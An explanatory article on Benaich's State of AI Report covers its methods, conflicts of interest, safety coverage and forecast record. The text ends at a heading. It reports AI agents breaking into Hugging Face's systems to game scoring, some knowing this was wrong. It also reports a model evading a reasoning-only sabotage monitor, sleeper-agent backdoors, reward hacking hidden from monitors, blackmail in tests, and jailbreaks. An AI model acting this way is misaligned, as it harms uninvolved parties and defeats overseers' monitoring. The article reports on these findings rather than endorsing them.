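# Nathan Benaich and the State of AI Report on AI safety and policy

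## Who is Nathan Benaich, and how is the State of AI Report made?

Nathan Benaich is a venture investor and the founder of Air Street Capital, which backs young artificial intelligence companies in Europe and North America. He also edits the State of AI Report, a free slide deck published every year since 2018. Each edition reviews about twelve months of AI research, business and politics, and recent editions have a separate section on safety. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. Journalists and policy researchers cite the report as a digest of the field. Benaich has investments in some of the companies it covers.

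Benaich studied biology at Williams College in the United States and then took a PhD in cancer research at Cambridge. In *State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the newest edition, Benaich (2026) traces his interest in AI to that doctorate, which also covered computational biology, and says he has invested in AI companies since 2013.

Benaich founded Air Street in 2019. In *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused venture capital*, Kahn (2020) reported that the firm had closed a $17 million fund with money from Twitter and from top executives at Google and the games company Supercell. By March 2026 Benaich had raised $232 million for a third fund. Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026) described it as the largest in Europe with a single general partner, the person who runs a fund and is responsible for its investments. The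 fund invests between $500,000 and $15 million in early rounds and up to $25 million in later ones. Its backers include US university endowments, foundations and hospitals, according to the firm's own publication, Air Street Press.

Several of the firm's holdings are in biology and defence. Air Street Press's *Air Street Capital*, the firm's review of 2025, describes Profluent, which trains language models on protein sequences to design new proteins such as gene editors, and Delfa, which sells software for running clinical trials. In defence, Polar Mist builds uncrewed vessels for reconnaissance and strike missions, and Delian Alliance Industries builds systems that find and attack targets autonomously. Air Street also owns part of two companies that build AI models, poolside (coding agents) and Black Forest Labs (images). Benaich's personal and earlier investments include Crusoe and Lambda,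 which supply computing power for AI, and the drug discovery company Enveda.

Besides investing, he runs the Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS), a yearly conference, and London.AI, a meetup for researchers and practitioners. He also writes a monthly State of AI newsletter.

### How an edition comes together

The first two editions came out in June and all the later ones in October. The reports have grown, though not steadily. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an index to the archive, lists 156 pages for 2018, 114 for 2022 and 313 for 2025. The sections change little. In 2021 they were Research, Talent, Industry, Politics and Predictions. The Predictions section contains forecasts for the coming year, which the authors grade in the next edition. By 2024 the report had a Safety section and no Talent section, and in 2025 Benaich added a survey.

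A typical slide makes a single point. One in the State of AI Report (2021) covers ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced computer chips. The slide has a headline about Europe waking up to its largest company, a short paragraph on the machines (which have over 100,000 parts and cost $150 million each), and bullet points on sales and market value. Slides on research papers follow the same format. One in the State of AI Report (2024) covers an Anthropic study of whether language models would tamper with their own training, and includes the caveat that the most severe behaviour occurred in only 45 of 32,768 trials. Many slides cover two or three papers and have less space for such detail.

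Editorial judgement determines what goes into the report. The 2021 and 2024 decks both end by describing their contents as a snapshot of "the things that caught our attention". In the 2026 essay, Benaich says that much of the work is deciding what deserves the reader's attention, checking what the evidence supports, and arguing it over with researchers and builders.

From 2018 to 2022, Benaich wrote the report with Ian Hogarth, an angel investor and co-founder of the concert service Songkick who later chaired the British government's AI safety body. In *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the project's website, Benaich calls himself the sole author since 2023. But he and Alex Chalmers both signed the 2024 deck, and Chalmers has his own slide under "About the authors". Chalmers was then Air Street's platform lead, and had earlier advised big technology companies, start-ups and investors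 on policy at the consultancy Milltown Partners.

Benaich thanked three collaborators on the 2025 report, Zeke Gillman, Nell Norman and Ryan Tovcimak. Their biographies, in a copy of the deck on a Chinese website, Benaich's *2025年人工智能现状报告* (2025), show some experience relevant to the safety and policy slides. Gillman was a technology policy fellow at Stanford who had worked in the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Norman was studying how language models could help phone scammers, and Tovcimak had tested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for weaknesses. In 2026 Benaich advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for up to $3,000. The duties included original analysis, charts, fact-checking and organising the peer review.

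Outside experts review the deck before Benaich publishes it. The 2025 edition had seventeen reviewers, including Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Reviewers with this expertise should catch technical mistakes. But Benaich is the report's editor, lead author and publisher, whereas a journal's reviewers report to an editor who did not write the paper. Some reviewers, including Nanda, also work for organisations whose research the report covers.

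### The Compute Index

With the 2022 edition, Benaich launched the Compute Index, which combines two quite different counts in a set of charts on the chips AI runs on.

Zeta Alpha, the project's data partner, does the first by searching openly available AI papers for the names of particular chips. Air Street Press's *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* reported 44,389 papers for NVIDIA that year, 1,702 for Google's own chips (TPUs) and 264 for AMD. The idea is that researchers adopt hardware early, so their papers can indicate what industry will use later. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) again put NVIDIA's share at about 91%, out of 49,339 mentions, a full-year total that Zeta Alpha projected from counts up to 1 June.

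Counting papers doesn't show how many chips were used, because a student's experiment on one processor counts as much as a project that used thousands. The largest developers also publish less and less of their best work, and researchers who reach a model through a cloud service often do not say, or know, what hardware it runs on. So the count for Google's chips fell by 7% in the 2026 projection even though Google is a leading developer and relies on them, while the count for Apple, whose computers people use to run small models at home or at work, passed AMD's. Air Street Press concedes that citations are "a poor measure of private, API-mediated, or closed-lab usage", which is most of what a regulator of frontier AI would want to know about.

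The second count sorts clusters, the large groups of chips in data centres, into deployed, installing and announced. This sorting may be the most useful part of the index for anyone interested in policy. In July 2026, 100,128 of the NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell chips the index tracked were deployed and 1.66 million were only announced. Some of the biggest announcements belong to sovereign AI programmes, in which a state tries to get computing power or models under its own control. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, for example, has plans for up to 600,000 chips, with a first phase of 18,000.

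The cluster figures vary in quality. Public supercomputing centres publish exact numbers, while those for large private companies are best estimates. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) gives the origin of each figure, and the entry for Colossus 2, Elon Musk's newest data centre, shows how much a single figure can affect the index. In July the index listed about 110,000 chips there, still being installed. In October it listed 550,000 as deployed, more than five times the deployed total for the whole chip line in July. The company's share prospectus in June had put the number in service at 220,000. The sources page discloses that the October figure comes from a post by Musk on X and not from a filing, but a reader who sees only the chart would not know this.

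### The practitioner survey

The 2025 edition included a survey of people who use AI. Outlook Business's *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* reports that 1,183 people responded between July and September 2025. Over 90% of them were highly educated professionals, spread across start-ups, public companies and universities. About 95% used AI at work or at home, 76% paid for at least one AI service themselves, and 92% said AI made them more productive. 47% called the improvement large or transformative.

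The survey was open to anyone, and the people most likely to find it and fill it in were those who follow AI closely. They would be heavy users of AI even if most professionals were not, and a bigger sample would not correct for that. If the 1,183 respondents had been drawn at random from all professionals, the sampling error on the 95% figure would be little more than one percentage point either way, but they chose to take part. Dubach (2025), in a blog post titled *The State of AI Report 2025*, first objected that the sample was small, then withdrew that objection but kept the one about selection. As a rough comparison, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the adoption of generative AI at 53% within three years, though it uses a different measure and covers a much wider population.

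The productivity figure is also weak because it records what people believe about their own work and has no comparison group. On the archive page for *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) acknowledges that the survey does not give an adoption rate for the population and is not a controlled experiment. His launch letter at Air Street Press (2025) was less careful, presenting the survey after the safety findings as evidence that "users love AI anyway". The Outlook Business headline went further and generalized the result to working professionals.

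A reader commenting at Air Street Press (2025) objected that the survey's wording and construction broke the normal rules for questionnaires, and that nobody should draw conclusions from it. The reply described the survey as an informal snapshot of a community, modelled on other industry surveys, and agreed that a better design would give better data. As an informal snapshot, the survey has some use. For instance, it suggests that keen adopters mostly buy access to models instead of building their own, and that integration time, privacy and a shortage of expertise hold them back.

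### Independence and financial interests

Benaich puts independence first among the things that set the report apart, by which he means that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. State of AI Report's *About the State of AI* also contrasts the report with vendor-sponsored ones. This claim of independence doesn't cover Benaich's own investments. He is a shareholder in businesses that sell AI models, robots, drugs, computing power and weapons systems, and he gains when customers, later investors and regulators think well of them, much as a sponsor would.

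The decks disclose conflicts of interest with varying precision. In 2021 the last slides named four companies in which Hogarth had invested (Anthropic, ClipDrop, Faculty AI and LabGenius) but none of Benaich's investments. At least two of these companies feature elsewhere in that deck. One slide covers the growth of ClipDrop, a photo app, and one prediction was that Anthropic would establish itself as a third force in research on artificial general intelligence. In 2024 the slide named no companies and referred readers to Air Street's online portfolio. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article about the 2025 edition in The Batch, the newsletter of education company DeepLearning.AI, says Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest".

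The 2026 launch essay is better about disclosing Benaich's investments. In it, he argues that robotics is close to a breakthrough, says he sees this through his investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey, and then praises results from Wayve and Odyssey. He also identifies Profluent as a portfolio company. These disclosures let readers discount his claims. But the same essay cites Enveda's eczema and asthma drug as a sign of progress without mentioning his stake. The 2025 launch letter presented Profluent's protein model as biology's first scaling law, also without a disclosure, in a year when Air Street put more money into the company. The Compute Index lists a 10,000-chip cluster at Lambda, based on Lambda's own blog, with no disclosure either.

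The report has no fixed rule for what it includes, so an outsider cannot tell whether a disinterested editor would have included Profluent or left out the same material to make room. None of this makes any particular statement in the report false.

### Reception

The report's website lists citations in The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and Harvard's Belfer Center, among others, and reviewers of the 2025 edition mostly liked it. The Batch praised its detailed context and its consistent perspective from year to year. Dubach thought the review of research was good, but said that the work of an AI investor "obviously comes with a lot of bias". His example was the 95% figure, where the problem is sampling more than investor bias.

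Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and its dangers, called the reports "consistently solid" and valued the 2025 edition as a general view from outside his own circle. He agreed with it about the small budgets of safety organisations. But he objected to its reliance on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two models' answers, which he no longer took seriously. He also thought its remarks about governments swapping "safety" for "security" were unfair to the UK institute, and he doubted that the Trump administration had much to do with the labs' lapses on safety.

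A steering committee of academics and industry experts produces Stanford's AI Index, the other well-known annual review of the field, according to UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. The Index publishes its underlying data, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that its list of notable models is hand-picked and not exhaustive. Benaich has no such committee overseeing him, and he devotes far more of his deck to interpretation and forecasts.

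## What has the report said about AI safety and policy since 2018?

The State of AI Report has had a politics section since its first edition. Safety began as a handful of slides in that section and got its own section in 2022. By 2026, the safety slides covered real attacks by AI agents, and export controls had expanded from chips alone to include AI models.

### Politics before safety

According to Benaich's list, the first three editions had the same five sections as the 2021 edition, including Politics but not Safety. The 2019 edition also had a section on China. The political material dealt largely with what states wanted from AI. In *State of AI Report 2018*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) described governments that were beginning to treat AI and semiconductors as strategic assets. In *State of AI Report 2019*, Benaich and Hogarth (2019) turned to oversight, surveillance and dependence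 on foreign technology.

The 2020 edition had a slide on Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher known for her work on AI ethics. Benaich and Hogarth opened the politics section of the 2021 edition with her departure from Google, which followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and the carbon emissions from training them. Their headline called it a firing, but the text gave both accounts. Google's Jeff Dean said Gebru had offered to resign unless the company met her conditions, and Gebru said Dean had fired her.

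Bias and surveillance are harms that people build into AI or commit with it. In these years, the report had no section on the possibility that a very capable future system might itself cause a catastrophe, which is what Benaich and Hogarth later meant by "AI safety".

### Counting safety researchers

The 2021 deck had five consecutive slides labelled "AI Safety", still under Politics. The first presented a model by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who estimated when somebody would be able and willing to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She assumed that a neural network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be enough, then projected when cheaper computing and better algorithms would make one feasible. Her median estimate was 2052. The next slide covered a survey of 524 researchers who had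 published at leading machine learning conferences, of whom 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. Benaich and Hogarth then asked whether enough people were working on safety if transformative AI might arrive within 30 years.

The State of AI Report did its own count and found fewer than 100 researchers across seven leading organisations working on alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that match human ones. DeepMind had the largest team, and Anthropic had the largest share of its staff on the problem, at 42%. The count included both company and academic labs but left out work on nearer-term safety problems. The summary at the front of the same deck gives a lower number, fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers "at the major AI labs", which may leave out the academic groups.

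In *State of AI Report 2022*, the post that launched the edition, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) compared an estimated 300 safety researchers "at large AI labs" with under 100 the year before. But the slide behind the estimate, in their 2022 deck, gives 300 as the number of people working full-time on AI safety, with no mention of large labs and no method. Beside it are bullet points about new non-profit groups and a PhD fellowship. The 2022 figure therefore seems to cover a whole field, while the 2021 figure covers one specialism at seven organisations. The field was certainly growing (more than 750 people took one online introductory course), but these two counts cannot show how fast, or whether the labs tripled their safety staff.

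The 2022 edition was also the first with a separate Safety section. CryptoGlobe's *Highlights from the 2023 State of AI Report* (2023) described the section as new in 2023, but the 2022 deck has one starting at slide 94, and Benaich and Hogarth's archive page for *State of AI Report 2022* (2022) also dates it to that year. The section opens with warnings from Alan Turing, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky that machines might one day take control. One slide cites a survey of natural language processing researchers in which nearly 40% of those who took a side thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

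Another slide covers safety funding, which came mainly from two donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The total was less than DeepMind alone had spent on its operations in 2018. Benaich and Hogarth included Anthropic's fundraising in this total, although a year earlier they had presented the company as a potential "third pole" of research towards artificial general intelligence. Including it overstated safety funding, so leaving it out would have strengthened their conclusion that safety funding trailed far behind.

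### The existential risk debate

OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the 2022 report came out. The next autumn, *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) said that safety had "shed its status as the unloved cousin" of AI research and that governments were paying attention. Benaich was less impressed by the results, noting that the AI community was deeply divided over existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many proposals for global governance also required cooperation between rival powers that were fighting over chips.

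The dispute over openness was part of the same debate. AI researchers had usually published their methods, but in 2023 several leading labs were abandoning the practice. Benaich complained that some technical reports on the best models contained nothing useful to researchers, and that other labs had stopped writing them. One of OpenAI's founders called the company's original open-source philosophy "flat out … wrong". Meta, by contrast, made its LLaMa models publicly accessible, an approach Benaich called "open(ish)". Secrecy both protects a company's profits and keeps dangerous models from people who would misuse them, so outsiders can't easily tell why a lab chose it.

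By then the British government had put Hogarth in charge of its Frontier AI Taskforce, and he had stepped back from the report. Three weeks after the 2023 edition came out, the government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Benaich's 2024 report, the United States, the UK, the EU, China and others agreed to cooperate on identifying safety problems, but nothing in the agreement was binding, and France wanted its own summit to focus on AI's benefits. Benaich also noted that the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, and that the United States, Japan and Canada set up smaller ones. Such institutes could build expertise on their own, but they relied on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

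In October 2023 President Biden had also ordered developers to notify the government and share their safety tests when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, slightly more than GPT-4 had needed. Benaich pointed out that a later president could easily revoke the order, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

In the launch essay for the 2024 edition, Air Street Press (2024) announced a "massive vibe shift" and wrote that existential risk had "taken a back seat" as companies tried to sell their products. The first safety slide in the deck is captioned "AI is dangerous" for 2023 and "Plz use my app" for 2024. Much of the case rests on events at OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. An employee revolt and an intervention by Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, brought him back. Benaich treats this as the start of a backlash against concern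 about existential risk, though he notes that the full circumstances remain unknown and that Altman's critics complained of secrecy as well as differences over safety.

Public discussion of AI safety had cooled by 2024, but that year's Safety section ran to 30 slides, compared with about a dozen in 2022, and most of the 30 covered research. The report also broadened its definition of AI safety. The 2022 edition defined it as the study of catastrophic risks from future AI, while the 2024 edition included risks from "minor to catastrophic".

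Many of the 2024 slides are about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI had taught GPT-4o mini to prioritise developers' instructions over users', and attackers defeated this within hours. Other slides cover hidden behaviour. Anthropic had deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved safely at first and maliciously later, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

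Benaich was more doubtful about the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI had compared people using GPT-4 with people using only the internet on tasks needed to create a biological threat. By his figures, the model improved experts' scores by 0.82 points out of ten and students' by 0.41. The think tank RAND found that the models of the time did not meaningfully change the risk of an attack. He ended the section by asking whether researchers were concentrating on the wrong harms, since most recorded misuse needed little skill. For instance, fraudsters had taken $25 million from the design firm Arup by posing as its finance chief with deepfakes.

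### Safety budgets in 2025

The report's account of government institutions was much bleaker a year later. In Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), Benaich wrote that the network of safety institutes had "collapsed", with the US no longer attending its meetings, and that the US and UK had rebranded "safety" as "security". The British institute did change its name that way in February 2025, but the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has neither word in its title. The 2025 edition also covered safety commitments that labs had missed or dropped, which Mowshowitz was reluctant to blame on the Trump administration.

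In the launch essay, Air Street Press called safety budgets "anemic" and put the combined 2025 spending of 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, less than frontier labs "burn in a day". The essay has no list of the organisations, no source for their budgets and no figure for the labs' daily spending.

Spending $133 million a day comes to about $48.5 billion a year. Whether the labs spent that much depends on what one counts. The total could be far higher if it includes the data centres that large technology companies build. In his 2026 essay, Benaich puts the planned capital spending of four American cloud companies at about $733 billion for that year, or $2 billion a day. But investors normally use "burn" for the cash a company loses after counting its revenue, and the claim is much harder to support in that sense. The $133 million also leaves out safety teams inside the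 labs and public bodies such as the UK institute. Outside groups clearly have small budgets compared with the companies they study, but the essay doesn't provide the evidence needed to support the comparison with a single day's spending.

The research slides that year were mostly about whether good behaviour under supervision could be trusted. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Benaich described a study in which reading that text helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in their tasks to earn rewards. But if developers then trained a model to pass this monitoring, it could learn to hide what it was doing. The problem came up again in 2026.

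### Chip export controls and China

The report was already discussing China's need for foreign chips in 2019. According to an article on WordLift's site, Benaich and Hogarth said that China spent seven times more importing semiconductors than it earned exporting them, and they expected China's $140 billion state fund to try to close the gap.

In 2022 the US government ordered NVIDIA and AMD to stop selling their latest AI chips to China, on grounds of national security. Benaich and Hogarth cited a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It found that nearly all of the 97 AI chips in those contracts were American designs. Benaich and Hogarth doubted that Chinese chipmakers could replace the American chips and thought the ban could stall a large part of Chinese industry, but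 they also asked whether it would spur China's own research.

By the 2023 edition, NVIDIA, Intel and AMD had adapted and were selling large numbers of chips that stayed within the limits. Shortly after it came out, the US restricted two of these chips as well, NVIDIA's A800 and H800. In the 2024 edition, Benaich described further measures against SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and efforts to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling before deadlines. Huawei had designed a training chip whose specifications nearly matched those of NVIDIA's older A100, but four out of five that SMIC made were reportedly defective.

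Despite this, the State of AI Report's summary of its 2024 edition concluded that the controls had "limited effects" on Chinese labs' ability to build capable models. The labs had stockpiled chips, chips they could still buy legally, smuggled chips, and cloud access to computers abroad. Air Street Press reported that by 2025 the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were within a few points of OpenAI on tests of reasoning and coding. By then the American government was taking a share of NVIDIA's revenue from China, which gave it a financial interest in the sales it had been trying to restrict.

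The strength of Chinese models shows that the controls did not keep China out of advanced AI, but they may still have had an effect, since Chinese labs might have done better with unlimited chips. A restriction can also take years to have its full effect, because labs can use stockpiled chips until they run out. Successive editions of the report describe the controls and the ways around them in useful detail, but they don't estimate how far behind or ahead China would have been without the controls.

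### Control over models in 2026

According to Benaich, a US government export directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans. It announced on 1 July that access was back.

The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company may have had no quick way to check its users' nationality, but Benaich doesn't discuss this in his launch essay. He also doesn't explain what the government was afraid of, or whether it withdrew the directive or Anthropic found another way to comply. Those details would help a foreign government or business judge how likely this is to happen again. He concludes that Washington could withdraw a critical technology from the rest of the world with immediate effect. This is true of models that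 people reach through an American company's servers, but not of open-weight models they have already downloaded.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, notes that by 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but according to Benaich, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. AI Weekly Wrap-Up (2026), a newsletter, reported in April that the defence secretary had banned the company from the Pentagon about two months earlier and labelled it a "supply chain risk". The newsletter also reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Claude despite the ban.

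Accepting any lawful use leaves the limits to legislators and courts, who may not have considered what AI makes possible, but a company that keeps its own restrictions is deciding what an elected government may do with a product it has bought. Benaich presents the dispute neutrally, as a contest over who sets the boundaries. He does not mention in the essay that his firm has a stake in the autonomous weapons maker Delian Alliance Industries.

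### The Hugging Face incident

The main safety story of the 2026 edition is an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards to test their hacking ability. During the test, the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Benaich cites, the agents ran code on 41 of the units that do the company's routine computing, reached credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private repositories.

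Two research groups, METR and Redwood (which the 2021 deck had listed as a new organisation with ten people), also studied the incident. They found that about 700 agents joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. Breaking in was a way to cheat the automatic scoring. Some agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their remit but joined anyway.

OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on purpose, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary product would do something similar. But the attack was real, and its victim had no part in the test. Benaich concludes that a badly specified goal can do harm far beyond the original task once agents can reach live systems. If some of the agents recognised that they were acting wrongly, a clearer goal alone would not have been enough. The evidence of what they recognised presumably comes from the text they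 wrote, which is not always a reliable guide to what a model is doing.

Benaich gives an example of this from OpenAI's sabotage tests, in which its model GPT-6 Astra had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could read only the model's reasoning, GPT-6 Astra escaped detection more often than earlier models had. When the monitor could also see its actions, it almost never escaped detection. That is encouraging for anyone who can watch everything an agent does, though the result comes from a single set of tests.

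To investigate the breach, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse the attackers' commands, but the safeguards on commercial American models blocked their requests because the material looked like an attack. They used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The agents that carried out the breach had been running with reduced safeguards.

The 2026 edition also covers deliberate misuse. Benaich cites a September report in which Anthropic described a group in northern Yemen that had used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but Anthropic said that the test appeared to have failed and that it had found no evidence of a working weapon in the field. The edition also describes Anthropic's experiments with training models on documents that explain its principles and on stories that illustrate them. In fictional test scenarios,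 this training cut the models' blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Benaich notes that nobody has yet established whether the improvement carries over to real use.

### The labs debate a slowdown

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its work on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic described pauses and rollbacks in selected research. The two companies stopped different work and set different conditions for resuming it. Benaich reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and employees of several frontier labs then called for an internationally coordinated slowdown in capability gains.

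The lab leaders disagreed about outside evaluation and about how much discretion each company should keep. A lab that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors, which is a reason both to coordinate and to doubt promises that outsiders can't check. The policy proposals now separate research on new capabilities from service to existing customers, so a lab could in principle pause the research and keep its income. That makes a pause easier to accept, but an inspector would have to tell the two activities apart inside the same company. Benaich asks who can require a pause, what permits a restart and how anyone verifies compliance, and his only answer is that it won't be easy.

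The essay also includes a figure that makes these questions more urgent, although Benaich does not connect the two. By Anthropic's internal measure, Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development work on models in August, up from under 1% in February, with people setting the tasks and supervising. If AI does more of the research, a pause that restricts only human researchers will cover less of it.

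In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth could count alignment researchers themselves, and in 2023 much of the argument over existential risk was public. But the 2026 incidents began inside companies, so the account of the Hugging Face breach relies on OpenAI's technical report and the study by METR and Redwood, and the account of the pauses relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

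## How good are the report's predictions?

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with six to ten predictions for the following year. In the next edition, the authors grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason. According to the accuracy page on the State of AI Report website, every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording after publication. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company responsible.

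### The record so far

By October 2026 the State of AI Report had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict hit rate is 33/69, or 48%. The half-credit rate, which counts each partial as half a hit, is (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57%.

| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
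| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

The 2025 predictions had the lowest strict hit rate of any year, compared with 53% overall for earlier years. If each of the ten had a 53% chance of being a hit, there would be two or fewer hits only about 4% of the time, so bad luck is a possible but not very good explanation. The rate that gives half credit for partials fell less because half of the ten were partials.

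One of the two hits is also questionable. Benaich predicted that a major AI lab would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which includes the full scorecard, first cites as evidence that Poolside, one of Air Street's holdings, released the weights of two models. NVIDIA also released a model, which supports the grade better, but the one-line reason doesn't show that either company was trying to please the administration.

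The authors think most of their failed predictions were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also too early.

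Two wrong predictions from 2024 have other explanations. Benaich expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because companies would struggle to find a market, but it roughly doubled to $3 billion. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes the increase to investors who were willing to pay for a possible future platform years before there was evidence of demand. He also predicted Apple's research would speed up the shift to AI that runs on people's own devices. The shift happened, but State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* credits small open-weight models and new hardware from other companies.

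It is easy to blame a failed prediction on timing, since many come true eventually if there is no deadline. Benaich accepts this on the accuracy page and defends the one-year limit. He was harder on himself than his rules required when he marked the Apple prediction as a miss. He says it had the right trend but the wrong actor, which fits his definition of a partial.

### Is 48% any good?

The authors reject comparisons between their 48% hit rate and a coin toss because most of their predictions are about things that rarely happen in a given year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. This is fair, since someone who picks ten events with a 10% chance each and gets five right has done very well. But the hit rate should then be judged against how likely each event looked at the time, and the authors never published an estimate.

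Some of the predictions were also fairly safe. Four were for things to stay roughly as they were: deep learning would remain dominant (2018), self-driving cars would still be in development (2019), global AI governance would make limited progress (2023) and NVIDIA's challengers would not weaken its position (2024). Three of these came true and one partly came true.

Without probabilities, nobody can work out whether the authors are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Suppose one forecaster had given all 69 events a 50% chance and another had given them all 90%. Both would have 33 hits, but the second would have been badly overconfident. The Brier score measures this difference by averaging (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the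 event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If partials count as events that did not happen, the first would score 0.25 and the second about 0.43.

The one outside check is *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that 31 people answered. Their median forecast was about 4 of the 8 predictions, with the middle half of the forecast between 3 and 5. The authors later graded 5 as correct, slightly more than the crowd expected. Because the crowd expected about half to come true, a coin flip was a reasonable benchmark for that year's predictions. The check covers only one year, and the forecasters were predicting the authors' grades, including any generosity in them.

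### Safety predictions

Only four of the 69 graded predictions have the label "Safety". Two were hits, one was a partial hit and one was a miss. Counting the partial hit as half gives a hit rate of 62.5%, but both full hits are doubtful.

In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major research institution would "go dark" and stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. They counted this prediction as correct, citing two cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studies AI alignment, had decided to keep its research private by default, and OpenAI had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. But MIRI was worried about speeding up the development of dangerous AI, and OpenAI about misuse such as fake news and spam. Neither is a geopolitical concern in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also published a paper on GPT-2 and released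 a smaller version of the model.

In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" would receive over $100 million in the next year. In the 2023 deck, Benaich graded this a hit because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion that September. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gives the same grade but cites the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, but it also builds and sells frontier models, so it is hard to call it a dedicated alignment organisation.

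There is a case for the grade. Anthropic would have needed to spend only 2.5% of the $4 billion on alignment, or 22% of the $450 million, to reach $100 million. The 2022 edition had also counted Anthropic's fundraising as safety funding, so the grade is at least consistent with that. But if Anthropic counts, one large funding round at one AI company was enough to make the prediction come true, so the result is weak evidence about funding for organisations that work only on alignment.

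If both safety hits counted as partials, the half-credit rate would fall from 62.5% to 37.5% (1.5 out of 4) for safety, but only from 57% to 56% for the whole record. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the report predicts safety developments, and four safety predictions are too few to judge by.

The miss was a 2019 prediction that at least one major AI company would substantially change how it was governed. The State of AI Report gave "Nope, business as usual" as the reason for marking it wrong.

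The prediction graded as partial dates from 2025, when Benaich predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, a State of AI Report essay written before the grading, set a strict test that required NATO or the UN Security Council to meet urgently because of a specific attack. A scheduled debate "does not clear the bar". The essay discussed a campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets and the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The campaign led to letters from Congress and agency briefings but no emergency debate.

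Benaich gave the prediction partial credit because the Security Council had discussed AI risks on 23 September. But the Council had already held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, before he made the prediction. Another discussion is weak grounds for partial credit when no attack is known to have prompted it.

### Policy predictions

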